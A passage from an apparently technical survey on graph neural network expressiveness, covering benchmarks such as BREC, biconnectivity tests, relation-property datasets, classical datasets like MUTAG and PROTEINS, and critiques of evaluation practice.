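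The best results so far come from *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026). Its network keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes (*i*, *k*). To update it, the network combines the vectors of (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *k*) for every node *j*, then averages the results using learned weights. This update follows folklore 2-WL, and versions that use triples and groups of four nodes follow folklore 3-WL and 4-WL. Each version separated exactly the BREC pairs that the corresponding algorithm separates.

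FloydNet separated all 270 pairs of graphs, although theory gave no reason to expect it to do better than PPGN. Yu and colleagues prove that FloydNet is at most as powerful as folklore 2-WL, but they don't prove that it reaches that power. They also point out that a weighted average, like a plain mean, can lose information. PPGN's shortfall on CFI graphs therefore comes from how that network trains, and other networks that work on pairs of nodes need not share it.

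The methods with the top scores need a lot of computation. With *N* nodes and groups of *k*, one layer takes time proportional to *N*<sup>*k*+1</sup>. A graph with 198 nodes has 39,204 ordered pairs but about 1.5 billion ordered groups of four, and the layer has to go through 198 candidates for each group. Colouring edges instead of nodes can gain power on regular graphs with less computation. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman* (2026) describes an algorithm that runs a pair-colouring procedure on the edges. Without any training, it separates 359 of the 400 pairs and every pair in SR25. Of the remaining 41 pairs, 40 are CFI pairs that folklore 2-WL also fails to separate.

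A high BREC score can also come from the input features instead of the network. In *CLEARMIND* (2026), a GIN separates 280 pairs when its nodes carry features derived from electrical resistance, but none when every node has the same features. The resistance features alone, with no trained weights, separate 217. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) compares many numerical descriptions of graphs and finds that four of them together separate as many BREC pairs as the whole collection. A fair comparison therefore needs to include the score for the features without the network.

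BREC is also slow to run, because each of the 400 pairs needs its own training. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) tests a GIN with a new readout, and the computation this readout needs depends on the graph's symmetries. Some BREC graphs have so many symmetries that the evaluation stopped after 260 pairs, of which the network had separated 56. BREC also never tests a trained network on new graphs, so even a score of 399 out of 400 does not show whether the network can learn a rule.

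### Cut nodes and cut edges

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity*, returned to testing a property, this time one with an easy algorithm. A cut edge is another name for a bridge, and a cut node is a node whose removal also splits a connected piece of the graph. In many molecules, the bonds that break in a reaction are cut edges. A depth-first search finds all cut nodes and cut edges in time proportional to the size of the graph, about as long as one layer of message passing takes, so one might expect graph networks to learn the task easily.

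Two graphs with six nodes show why message-passing networks cannot detect cut nodes or cut edges. The first is two triangles joined by an edge. The second is a ring of six nodes with an extra edge between two opposite nodes. In both graphs, two adjacent nodes have degree 3, and each has two other neighbours of degree 2. The remaining four nodes have degree 2, with one neighbour of degree 2 and one of degree 3. Colour refinement therefore stops after one round with the same colour counts for both graphs. But the edge joining the triangles is a cut edge and its ends are cut nodes, while the second graph has no cut edges or cut nodes.

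Counting triangles would separate this pair, but not larger versions of it. In a larger version, one graph is two rings of *m* nodes joined by an edge, and the other is a ring of 2*m* nodes with an edge between two opposite nodes. If each *m*-node ring has more nodes than any pattern the network counts, no counted pattern contains a cycle that occurs in either graph, and the counts agree at corresponding nodes. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a network such as GSN cannot tell whether a graph has a cut node or a cut edge, whatever finite set of connected patterns it counts. They found the same failure in several other designs that go beyond colour refinement.

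What these networks lack is information about distance. Zhang and colleagues let every node look at all the others in each round, together with how far away they are:

$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(\{\!\{ \big(\mathrm{dist}(v,u),\, c^{(t-1)}(u)\big) : u \in V \}\!\}\big).$$

This separates the six-node pair in the first round. A node of degree 2 in the first graph has two nodes at distance 1, one at distance 2 and two at distance 3. In the second graph the numbers are two, two and one.

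With shortest-path distances, the procedure identifies all cut edges but not all cut nodes. Identifying all cut nodes requires resistance distance, which treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two nodes. In a square, the shortest path between opposite corners has length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as if every route had to pass through the corner in between. But the resistance is 3/4 between neighbouring corners and 1 between opposite corners, which is less than 3/4 + 3/4 because current can also flow around the other side. Resistances add up exactly only when every path between the two end nodes passes through the middle node, which makes the middle node a cut node.

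The table shows how much computation one round takes on a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, excluding the initial calculation of distances. The last column is for a graph with 60 nodes, each of degree 4.

| Procedure | Cut nodes | Cut edges | Cost per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement, with or without pattern counts | no | no | *n* + *m* | 180 |
| With shortest-path distances | no | yes | *n*² | 3,600 |
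| With both distances | yes | yes | *n*² | 3,600 |
| Marking each node in turn, with exchange between the copies | yes | yes | *n*(*n* + *m*) | 10,800 |
| Folklore 2-WL | yes | yes | *n*³ | 216,000 |

The procedure cannot identify cut nodes if the marked copies run separately, without exchanging information. Zhang and colleagues also built Graphormer-GD, a transformer that uses both distances. It detected cut nodes and cut edges with perfect accuracy in their experiments.

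Biconnectivity and BREC measure different abilities. Colour refinement with shortest-path distances finds every cut edge, but it separates only 83 pairs on BREC. GSN separates 254 and cannot solve any of the biconnectivity tasks. Distances do help on BREC's easier pairs. In *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), one layer of message passing with resistance-type distances separates most of the pairs on which only colour refinement fails.

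### Sixteen properties and three kinds of score

Che and colleagues go beyond cut nodes and cut edges to cover 16 properties of relations, which can be drawn as directed graphs with loops. Five are basic, such as being reflexive (every node has a loop), antisymmetric (no two nodes have edges in both directions) or connex (any two nodes have an edge in at least one direction). Five more describe functions, such as every node having exactly one outgoing edge. The other six combine basic properties. A total order, for example, is reflexive, antisymmetric, transitive and connex.

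Random sampling would almost never produce some of these graphs. Of the 2¹⁶⁹ directed graphs on 13 numbered nodes, only 13! are total orders, fewer than one in 10⁴¹. Che and colleagues therefore used Alloy, a language for software specifications. A user writes the property as a logical rule, Alloy turns the rule into a formula, and a solver lists graphs that satisfy or violate the property.

They generated graphs of 11 sizes for each property, in two families. GraphRandom pairs the graphs that have the property with random ones that lack it. GraphPerturb pairs them with near misses, one or two edges away. This makes 2 · 16 · 11 = 352 datasets, most of them with 10,000 graphs. A network trains only on the smallest size and is tested on the ten larger ones. Three combinations of the families give three scores:

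| Score | Training graphs | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | random | random, larger |
| Sensitivity | perturbed | perturbed, larger |
| Robustness | random | perturbed, larger |

Each score is an average of the ten accuracies, weighted by graph size:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} n_j \cdot \mathrm{accuracy}_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} n_j}.$$

Che and colleagues used the tests to compare nine pooling methods. These ranged from sums and means to attention, which learns how much weight to give each node, and second-order pooling, which also records products of vector components. They used five GIN layers with cycle counts as extra features below every pooling method.

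Generalisability was high for most properties and almost perfect for those about functions. Sensitivity was lower. The best methods scored about 0.77 for antisymmetry, 0.65 for transitivity and 0.57 for non-strict order. For connex and total order, all nine methods scored about 0.5, the same as guessing. Robustness was the lowest of the three, and scores fell to about 0.5 even for the properties about functions.

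Che and colleagues conclude that the pooling methods cannot pick up small structural changes. For total orders, their own definitions point to another explanation, which they do not discuss. A total order on *n* nodes has a loop at every node and exactly one edge between any two nodes, so the number of edges is always

$$n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Adding or removing one edge changes this number, so the count alone is enough to detect any one-edge change. The generator tries one-edge changes first, and any of them destroys a total order, so nearly all the perturbed graphs should differ from a total order by one edge. A network that can add up degrees has all the information it needs to detect these changes.

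The right number of edges depends on *n*, but the training graphs all have the same size. A network trained on seven nodes could learn that a total order has 28 edges. That rule is perfect on the training data but rejects every larger graph, and so scores exactly 50%. All total orders of one size are also the same graph with different numberings. To a permutation-invariant network, thousands of training examples on seven nodes amount to a single graph with the property and at most 49 one-edge changes of it. These examples don't show how the rule should change with *n*. The score of 0.5 therefore suggests a failure across sizes, which fits Che and colleagues' own curves, where sensitivity usually starts high on small graphs and falls sharply as they grow.

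The properties with high sensitivity scores also fit this explanation. Surjectivity, where nearly all methods scored close to 1.0, requires every node to have at least one incoming edge. A network can check this at each node, and the rule is the same for every *n*. Connex requires every node to have an edge to or from each of the *n* − 1 others, so the rule again changes with size. But connex graphs of the same size can have different numbers of edges, so counting edges would not reveal that one is missing. The score for connex may therefore reflect both problems. Testing the networks on new perturbed graphs of the training size would separate the two.

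Robustness probably also fell because the network could tell the two training classes apart by their number of edges. A function on ten nodes has 10 of the 100 possible edges, while a typical random directed graph has about 50. Learning that functions have few edges is enough to separate these classes, but it doesn't teach the network to reject a graph with 11 edges.

The comparison between pooling methods is less certain than the differences between the three scores. The study defines partial order and non-strict order identically, as reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive. They differ only in that training used six-node graphs for one and seven-node graphs for the other. Che and colleagues divide each method's score by the average of all nine, so 1 is average. Attentional second-order pooling came last on partial order (0.949) and first on non-strict order (1.036). Across the nine methods,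 the relative score changed by 0.030 on average between the two properties, which is more than the methods' average distance from 1 on either property (0.025 and 0.017).

Some of the ranking may still reflect real differences between the methods. The Graph Multiset Transformer method was above average on both, with 1.077 and 1.031, and it also led on strict order, which is the same kind of relation without loops. Over all properties and scores, the methods range only from 0.968 to 1.035, and five of the nine lie between 0.987 and 0.997. Differences as small as those among the five could easily come from the choice of training graphs.

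### Links and algorithms

Except for finding cut nodes and edges, all the tests so far require one answer per graph. But many applications need a prediction about two nodes, such as whether two people in a social network are likely to know each other. In *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks*, Lachi, Ferrini and colleagues (2025) introduced the first synthetic benchmark for how well graph neural networks tell such pairs, or links, apart.

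The usual way to represent a pair of nodes is to compute a vector for each node and combine the two vectors. In a ring of six nodes, all nodes are alike, so this method gives a pair of neighbouring nodes the same representation as a pair of opposite nodes. Lachi and colleagues prove that more power at the level of nodes does not help, because any permutation-invariant method must treat nodes alike if a symmetry of the graph swaps them. The network needs information about the two nodes together to distinguish such pairs.

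Several methods add information about how the two nodes of a link relate to each other. NCN adds the vectors of their common neighbours, ELPH counts the nodes at each combination of distances from the two ends, and SEAL labels the surrounding nodes by these distances before message passing. In the ring, adjacent nodes have no common neighbour, and neither do opposite nodes, so NCN still cannot separate the two links, while ELPH and SEAL can. This example conflicts with part of the ranking that Lachi and colleagues derive, in which NCN with enough layers is at least as expressive as ELPH. Their general formula sums over all neighbours of either node, whereas NCN uses only the common ones.

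Algorithmic tests put more weight on learning. CLRS-30, a benchmark from 2022, tests whether networks can reproduce the results of 30 textbook algorithms, including searches, shortest paths, and finding cut nodes and cut edges. Its inputs include a number for each node, so the colour-refinement limit does not apply. Yu and colleagues list validation scores of 100% for an ordinary message-passing network on finding both cut nodes and cut edges. But Deep Sets, which was designed for sets rather than graphs, also scores above 99% on both tasks, so these validation graphs hardly separate the networks.

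The main test uses larger inputs than the training data. FloydNet averaged 96.64% on this test across all 30 algorithms. In a harder version, Yu and colleagues trained it on inputs of size 16 and tested it on inputs of size 160. It remained highly accurate on breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. It did better on most tasks when it was trained only on the final answers, without the algorithm's intermediate steps.

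The amount of training data could matter more than the network's architecture. For an algorithm that finds a word in a text, FloydNet trained on a fixed dataset scored 100% on validation inputs but only 27% on the larger test inputs. With the same settings and a constant supply of new training examples, the test score rose to 99%.

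## How do property tests compare with accuracy on classical benchmarks?

Random colours raised CLIP's scores on the property tests by 35 to 81 percentage points, but raised its accuracy on five classical benchmark datasets by less than four. Dasoulas and colleagues pointed to the noise in these small datasets and argued that property tests measure expressive power better. The noise is real, but a more basic reason for the contrast is that colour refinement already separates nearly all the different graphs in the classical datasets. Greater expressive power can therefore add almost nothing to accuracy on them, which depends mostly on how well a network generalises.

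### Five small datasets

Until about 2020, most papers on graph classification reported accuracy on the same few public datasets. Dasoulas and colleagues used five of them in 2019:

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Node labels | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 7 | whether a compound causes mutations |
| PTC | 344 | 14.3 | 19 | whether a compound causes cancer in rats |
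| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 | 3 | whether a protein is an enzyme |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 19.8 | none | which of two film genres a graph comes from |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 13.0 | none | which of three film genres a graph comes from |

In MUTAG and PTC, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In PROTEINS, a node is a building block of the folded protein, such as a helix, and edges join blocks that are close in the amino-acid chain or in space. Each IMDB graph shows one actor and that actor's colleagues, with an edge between any two people who appeared in the same film. The IMDB nodes have no labels, so Dasoulas and colleagues followed the usual practice of using each node's degree as its feature.

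### What colouring added

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the result for the best-performing number of colourings, which was 8 for MUTAG and PTC and 4 for PROTEINS.

| Method | MUTAG | PTC | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisfeiler-Leman kernel | 90.4 ± 5.7 | 59.9 ± 4.3 | 75.0 ± 3.1 | 73.8 ± 3.9 | 50.9 ± 3.8 |
| GIN | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 52.3 ± 2.8 |
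| CLIP, no colouring | 90.0 ± 5.1 | 65.9 ± 4.0 | 77.0 ± 3.2 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 52.5 ± 2.6 |
| CLIP, 1 colouring | 91.1 ± 7.0 | 65.3 ± 12.8 | 75.1 ± 4.5 | 75.2 ± 3.9 | 52.2 ± 4.0 |
| CLIP, 16 colourings | 91.7 ± 6.0 | 66.5 ± 5.4 | 76.6 ± 2.8 | 76.0 ± 2.7 | 52.5 ± 4.5 |
| CLIP, best number | 93.9 ± 4.0 | 67.9 ± 7.1 | 77.1 ± 4.4 | 76.0 ± 2.7 | 52.5 ± 3.0 |

The largest gain was on MUTAG, where accuracy rose from 90.0% to 93.9%. On PROTEINS, it rose from 77.0% to 77.1%, or one more correctly classified protein out of 1,113. On the connectivity test, 16 colourings added 43 points.

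The versions also rank differently on most of the real datasets. Scores on the synthetic tests rose with the number of colourings, but MUTAG is the only real dataset with the same order. On the other four, the version with one colouring scored slightly lower than the version with none. These differences are too small to show that colours do harm, but the results don't suggest that the ranking on property tests carries over to real datasets.

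Dasoulas and colleagues suggested that the gains were small either because the datasets are small, which makes the scores vary a lot, or because the tasks are inherently difficult. They also noted that on three of the five datasets, no recent method was significantly better than older ones such as the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel. They concluded from this that property tests may be better suited to measuring expressive power.

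### How noisy the scores are

Ten-fold cross-validation splits MUTAG into folds of 18 or 19 compounds, so a single compound changes a fold's accuracy by more than five points. If a network is right about 90% of compounds, chance alone gives the fold scores a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\cdot 0.1}{18.8}} \approx 6.9\%,$$

and the mean over all ten folds has a standard error of about 2.2 points. CLIP's gain of 3.9 points corresponds to seven compounds.

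A *t*-test compares such a gain with its standard error. For MUTAG the ratio is

$$\frac{93.9-90.0}{\sqrt{(4.0^2+5.1^2)/10}} \approx 1.9,$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. This overstates the evidence, because the 93.9% is the best of several numbers of colourings. Dasoulas and colleagues themselves say that no number of colourings was significantly better than any other. For connectivity, the same ratio is 34.

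Noise makes small gains on PROTEINS impossible to confirm, but it does not explain why the gains were small. PROTEINS has 1,113 graphs and the connectivity test has 1,000, and the standard deviations are similar, at 3 to 4 points for CLIP on PROTEINS and 4.4 for GIN on connectivity. A gain of 43 points on PROTEINS would have been obvious, and even a gain of five would have been about three standard errors.

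One clear advantage property tests still have is that a researcher can generate as many graphs as needed. Suppose two networks have true accuracies near 90% that differ by one percentage point. If each is tested on its own sample, a researcher would need about 7,200 graphs per sample, or 38 times the size of MUTAG, for that difference to equal two standard errors.

### Choosing the epoch on the test folds

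The GIN and CLIP scores in the table are also too high because the researchers used the same folds to choose when to stop training and to measure accuracy, as in the property tests. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on the held-out fold after every epoch (one pass through the training data), averaged the results for each epoch across the ten folds, and reported the highest average. Dasoulas and colleagues did the same.

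Suppose a network trained on MUTAG guesses at random on 20 of the 188 compounds, so that its predictions for them change from epoch to epoch. On average it gets 10 of them right, but the best of 50 independent epochs gets about 15 right. Reporting that epoch adds 5/188, or 2.7 percentage points, to the accuracy, although the network has not improved. In real training, consecutive epochs give similar predictions, so it would take many more than 50 to produce the same gain.

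The choice of other settings favours the coloured version of CLIP in the same way. Dasoulas and colleagues tried two layer widths, three depths and two batch sizes, which makes 12 combinations. For the coloured version, they also tried four numbers of colourings, which makes 48. If the scores varied independently with a standard error of 2.2 points, the best of 48 would exceed the best of 12 by about 1.3 points on average. The scores all come from the same graphs, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it could still account for part of the gain on MUTAG.

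Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, measured five networks without this flaw. They held out each of ten folds in turn and chose all settings on a separate part of the remaining graphs. They then trained three new networks with those settings from different random starts, used another small part of the training graphs to decide when to stop, and only then measured accuracy on the held-out fold. This took more than 47,000 training runs on nine datasets, which did not include MUTAG or PTC.

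GIN's accuracy was 73.3% on PROTEINS, 71.2% on IMDB-BINARY and 48.5% on IMDB-MULTI, compared with published scores of 76.2%, 75.1% and 52.3%. These drops of three to four points are far larger than any gain from colouring on the same datasets. On the IMDB datasets, the input format may also have contributed, since Xu and colleagues gave each possible degree its own component, while Errica and colleagues supplied the degree as a single number.

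### Baselines that ignore the edges

Errica and colleagues also tested baseline classifiers that do not use the edges directly. For three of the chemical datasets, the baseline counts how often each node label occurs and feeds the counts to a small neural network. For the other datasets, it transforms each node's features, adds up the results and classifies the sum. On the social datasets, both the baseline and the graph neural networks received node degrees, which give the baseline some information about the edges.

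| Dataset | Baseline (%) | Best graph network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| D&D (proteins) | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 69.8 | 80.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| COLLAB (scientists) | 70.2 | 75.6 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions) | 82.2 | 89.9 |
| REDDIT-5K (online discussions) | 52.2 | 56.1 |

No graph network beat the baseline, which uses no edges and scores 75.8% on PROTEINS, on any of the three protein datasets. Either these tasks do not require the edges, or the networks fail to use them well. Errica and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because chemists know that structure affects how molecules behave. In either case, a small difference between two networks' scores on PROTEINS is not evidence that one is more expressive.

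A property test with identical node features does not allow this shortcut. If the graphs are all regular with the same size and degree, a classifier that ignores the edges cannot tell them apart.

### How much room the datasets leave

To find out whether the limits of message passing matter on real data, one can calculate the highest accuracy that any message-passing network could reach. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran colour refinement on every graph in eleven datasets and grouped the graphs with equal colour counts. A message-passing network must give all the graphs in a group the same answer, so the best it can do is to choose the most common class in each. If $n_{g,y}$ is the number of graphs of class *y* in group *g*, and *N* is the number of graphs in total, the ceiling is

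$$\frac1N\sum_{g}\max_{y}\, n_{g,y}.$$

Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) made the same calculation in *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Measurement Modeling* and added a second one, in which two graphs share a group only if they are isomorphic. The second calculation gives the highest accuracy any permutation-invariant network can reach. Random colours cannot raise this limit, because they don't indicate which of two identical graphs has which label.

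| Dataset | Different graphs | Ceiling for colour refinement, 3 rounds (%) | Ceiling for any network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 175 of 188 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| PTC (male rats) | 328 of 344 | 99.13 | 99.13 |
| PROTEINS | 1,069 of 1,113 | 99.73 | 99.73 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 537 of 1,000 | 88.60 | 88.60 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 387 of 1,500 | 63.27 | 63.27 |

The two ceilings are the same for all five datasets. In MUTAG, colour refinement groups a few different compounds together, but they have the same label. The low ceilings for the IMDB datasets come from repeated graphs. IMDB-MULTI contains only 387 different graphs among 1,500, and many copies have different genres, so more expressive power cannot help classify them.

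So the colour-refinement limit did not lower CLIP's accuracy by even one point on any of these datasets, and removing it could not have directly produced the gain on MUTAG. On PROTEINS, the limit explains at most 0.3 points of GIN's 26.7% error in the controlled comparison. In the *k*-hop tests, by contrast, the limit means that message passing can do no better than guessing.

Akbiyik, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *GRAPHTESTER*, extended the calculation to more than 40 datasets, including tasks that involve predicting a number or a label for each node. Their results show how much of the separation comes from node features. On PTC, for example, the ceiling after three rounds is 89.8% without atom types and 99.1% with them. Atom types break many of the symmetries that prevent message passing from telling graphs apart, whereas property tests give every node the same feature and so provide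 no such help. For the two IMDB datasets, Akbiyik and colleagues list slightly higher ceilings, 89.6% and 63.9%. These conflict with the other study's count of identical graphs, which alone limits accuracy to 88.6% and 63.3%.

A task can have a high ceiling and still be hard. On MUTAG, a lookup table based only on the number of atoms in each compound can fit 86.2% of the labels, because many sizes occur in only a few compounds. When nearly every graph is in a group of its own, a lookup table can fit any labels almost perfectly. The ceiling shows whether a network could memorise the dataset, but accuracy on new graphs depends on whether the network learns a rule that also holds for them.

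The ceilings also cast doubt on one of Errica and colleagues' arguments. A baseline with 10,000 hidden units reached only about 67% accuracy on its NCI1 training graphs, while GIN fitted almost all of them. They took this as evidence that structure strongly affects how well a model can fit the data. But Zopf calculates that atom counts alone would allow 91.3%, so the baseline was far below its own limit and at least part of its failure came from training.

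### The case against property tests as a guide

If real tasks rarely require more power than colour refinement has, a high score on a property test is a poor reason to choose a network for them. Subramonian and colleagues asked 18 people who work on graph learning to define expressive power, and 14 of them had experience proving results about it. Thirteen described it as the ability to tell different graphs apart, and six as the ability to approximate any function on graphs. Ten said an expressive network should also give similar graphs similar representations, and eight said it should not.

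In a survey, 18 specialists rated the relevance of expressive power to real tasks at 3.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave generalisation a higher priority than expressive power, 5.0 against 4.2. The survey shows that specialists use the same term for different things, but it cannot show how networks behave.

Colour refinement only determines whether two graphs are the same or different. Changing one edge can change the colours of many nodes, and two graphs that differ by several edges can have identical colour counts. In practice, tasks such as predicting how many edges must change to turn one graph into another therefore need information that the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy does not measure. The original property-testing framework took distance into account through its ε-far graphs.

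Subramonian and colleagues also compared the groups produced by colour refinement with the labels in several benchmarks. They used adjusted mutual information, a score that is 1 when two groupings match and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. The scores were close to 0, and they concluded that telling graphs apart gives practically no information about their labels. This conclusion is too strong for a dataset such as PROTEINS, where 1,050 of the 1,113 graphs are alone in their group. When every graph is alone in its group, the score is 0 whatever the labels are, even if they follow a simple structural rule. The result is more informative for IMDB-MULTI, where most graphs share a group with others.

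Their comparison with trained networks does not have this problem. They trained GIN on the benchmarks and measured how similar its vectors were for pairs of graphs with the same label and pairs with different labels. GIN had learned to ignore differences that the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel records, and on every dataset except PTC its similarities were more informative than the kernel's about whether two graphs had the same label.

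They propose to define expressive power by performance on a benchmark for a particular task. Under this definition, a connectivity test measures how well a network recognises connectivity, which is useful if the task requires it, but it does not measure expressive power in general.

### When more power makes predictions worse

Extra power can also lower accuracy on new graphs, as in the cycle-counting experiment of Maskey and colleagues. They generated 3,000 random graphs, added up the number of triangles and four-node cycles in each, and gave a graph the label 1 if its total was above the median. They then trained seven kinds of network, listed here from the least to the most expressive:

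| Network | Accuracy on new graphs (%) |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9 |
| With triangle counts | 86.6 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6 |
| Subgraph network | 86.2 |
| Local network on pairs | 85.4 |
| Local folklore network on pairs | 84.5 |

All seven networks scored above 99% on their training graphs. Message passing cannot count these cycles, yet it scored 84.9%, presumably because graphs with more edges tend to have more short cycles. The last three networks can count the cycles correctly, but they scored barely higher than message passing or slightly lower. There were many ways to fit the training labels, and these networks did not learn the one based on cycles.

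A theorem by Maskey and colleagues suggests why. They measure the distance between two graphs by comparing the trees that message passing sees around their nodes, after adding whatever extra information a network uses, such as cycle counts. Let ξ be the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. In simplified form, their bound is

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \frac{\text{complexity}}{N^{2\alpha}} + C\,\xi,$$

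where *N* is the number of training graphs, α is any number below 1/4, and *C* reflects how quickly the labels can change with distance. The training error also counts graphs that the network gets right by too small a margin. A network that takes more details into account finds more differences between graphs, so ξ can only grow. If the labels depend on those details, the extra distance is worth having. If they don't, the bound gets worse for no benefit.

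The bound suggests which way error should change, but it cannot predict an error rate, because its value on real datasets is around 10,000 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. An upper bound also cannot prove that a more expressive network must do worse. The experiments do agree with the bound in one respect, since accuracy on three real molecular datasets fell as the distance of test graphs from the training set grew.

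Later work is consistent with this. Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet, which matches folklore 2-WL on BREC, reached zero training loss too early when counting small patterns in whole graphs, and then did worse on new graphs. They generated a larger training set of 50,000 graphs for those tasks. *AutoGrable* (2026), a study of how to turn tables into graphs, concludes from earlier work that generalisation depends on whether the groups a model can distinguish align with the labels.

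Even on real molecules, the method that separates graphs better is not always the more accurate one. ZINC is a dataset of small molecules for which a network must predict a chemical score. Akbiyik and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of extra node feature, one based on eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph and one based on random walks. The eigenvectors allowed higher accuracy in principle, and a single eigenvector was enough to reach that limit. But random-walk features had given better predictions in an earlier study of trained networks. One proposed explanation is that eigenvectors make molecules easy to identify through details irrelevant to their chemistry, which makes a network more likely to memorise them.

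### Where extra structure helps

Structure beyond colour refinement can still be useful. In the experiment with short cycles, adding the right counts raised accuracy by 13 points. Such counts are a natural choice for chemistry, where rings affect how a molecule behaves.

Message passing cannot distinguish some real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C<sub>10</sub>H<sub>18</sub>. Colour refinement cannot distinguish their carbon skeletons, so a message-passing network given only atoms and bonds must predict the same value for both molecules, whatever the property.

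Random-walk features distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. For each node, they give the probability that a random walk is back at its start after one step, two steps and so on. In bicyclopentyl, a walk can return after five steps by going around a ring. In decalin, every cycle has an even length, so a walk cannot return after an odd number of steps.

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, tested these features on PCQM4Mv2, which has more than three million molecules. The features lowered the mean error of GINE, a version of GIN that also uses bond types, from 0.0913 to 0.0898. This drop of 0.0015 is only a 1.6% improvement, but it is much larger than the standard deviations over repeated runs, which were 0.0002 and 0.0001. An improvement of that size would be impossible to detect on MUTAG. The experiment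 does not show how much of the gain comes from rings, since the features also describe other aspects of a molecule's structure.

In the same experiment, enlarging and retuning the network reduced the error nearly 20 times as much as adding random-walk features did. For years, papers had compared new architectures with a GINE result of 0.1195 from 2021. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reduced this error to 0.0913 before adding any features, by enlarging the network to 20 layers and tuning its settings again. This closed most of the gap to the graph transformers that had seemed far better, although the best of them still had a lower error, 0.0832.

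Extra expressive power can therefore improve predictions on real molecules, but the improvement is easy to confuse with the effect of a larger or better-tuned network. A fair test would compare two networks that are the same size, equally well tuned, and different only in the graph structures they can distinguish. Comparing CLIP with and without colours comes close to this, but Dasoulas and colleagues did so on datasets too small to reveal a gain of one or two per cent.

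### The dispute over benchmarks

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that poor benchmarks threaten the whole field of graph learning. They criticise MUTAG because its 188 graphs are too few for reliable comparisons. They also object that many datasets represent molecules as flat graphs, although chemists care about their three-dimensional shape. Another of their complaints is that papers compare well-tuned new networks with poorly tuned old ones. They believe that networks motivated by theory often seem better than they are because their inventors do not compare them with the strongest competitors.

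One experiment replaced the bonds of every molecule with the edges of a fixed, highly regular graph that contains no chemical information, for three kinds of network on three molecular datasets. The meaningless edges reportedly matched or beat the real ones in five of the nine cases. That count overstates the evidence, because the meaningless edges had the higher mean in only three cases, and each score is an average of only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points. On one dataset, about whether molecules can enter the brain, the real bonds gave the higher mean for all three networks. The experiment does confirm Errica and colleagues' 2019 recommendation that benchmarks report a baseline without edges.

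Bechler-Speicher and colleagues discuss an obvious objection to the gloomy forecast, which is that neural networks for three-dimensional structures have had great success in predicting protein structures and simulating materials. They answer that this success came from real applications and good data, and that graph structure often plays only a secondary part in it.

Their remedies would change both kinds of evaluation. They suggest hidden test sets, so that researchers can't use the test graphs to choose an epoch. They also recommend problems from combinatorial optimisation, such as routing delivery vehicles. As with property tests, researchers can generate as many of these problems as they need and make the test graphs larger than the training graphs. Better solutions to these problems also have a practical use.
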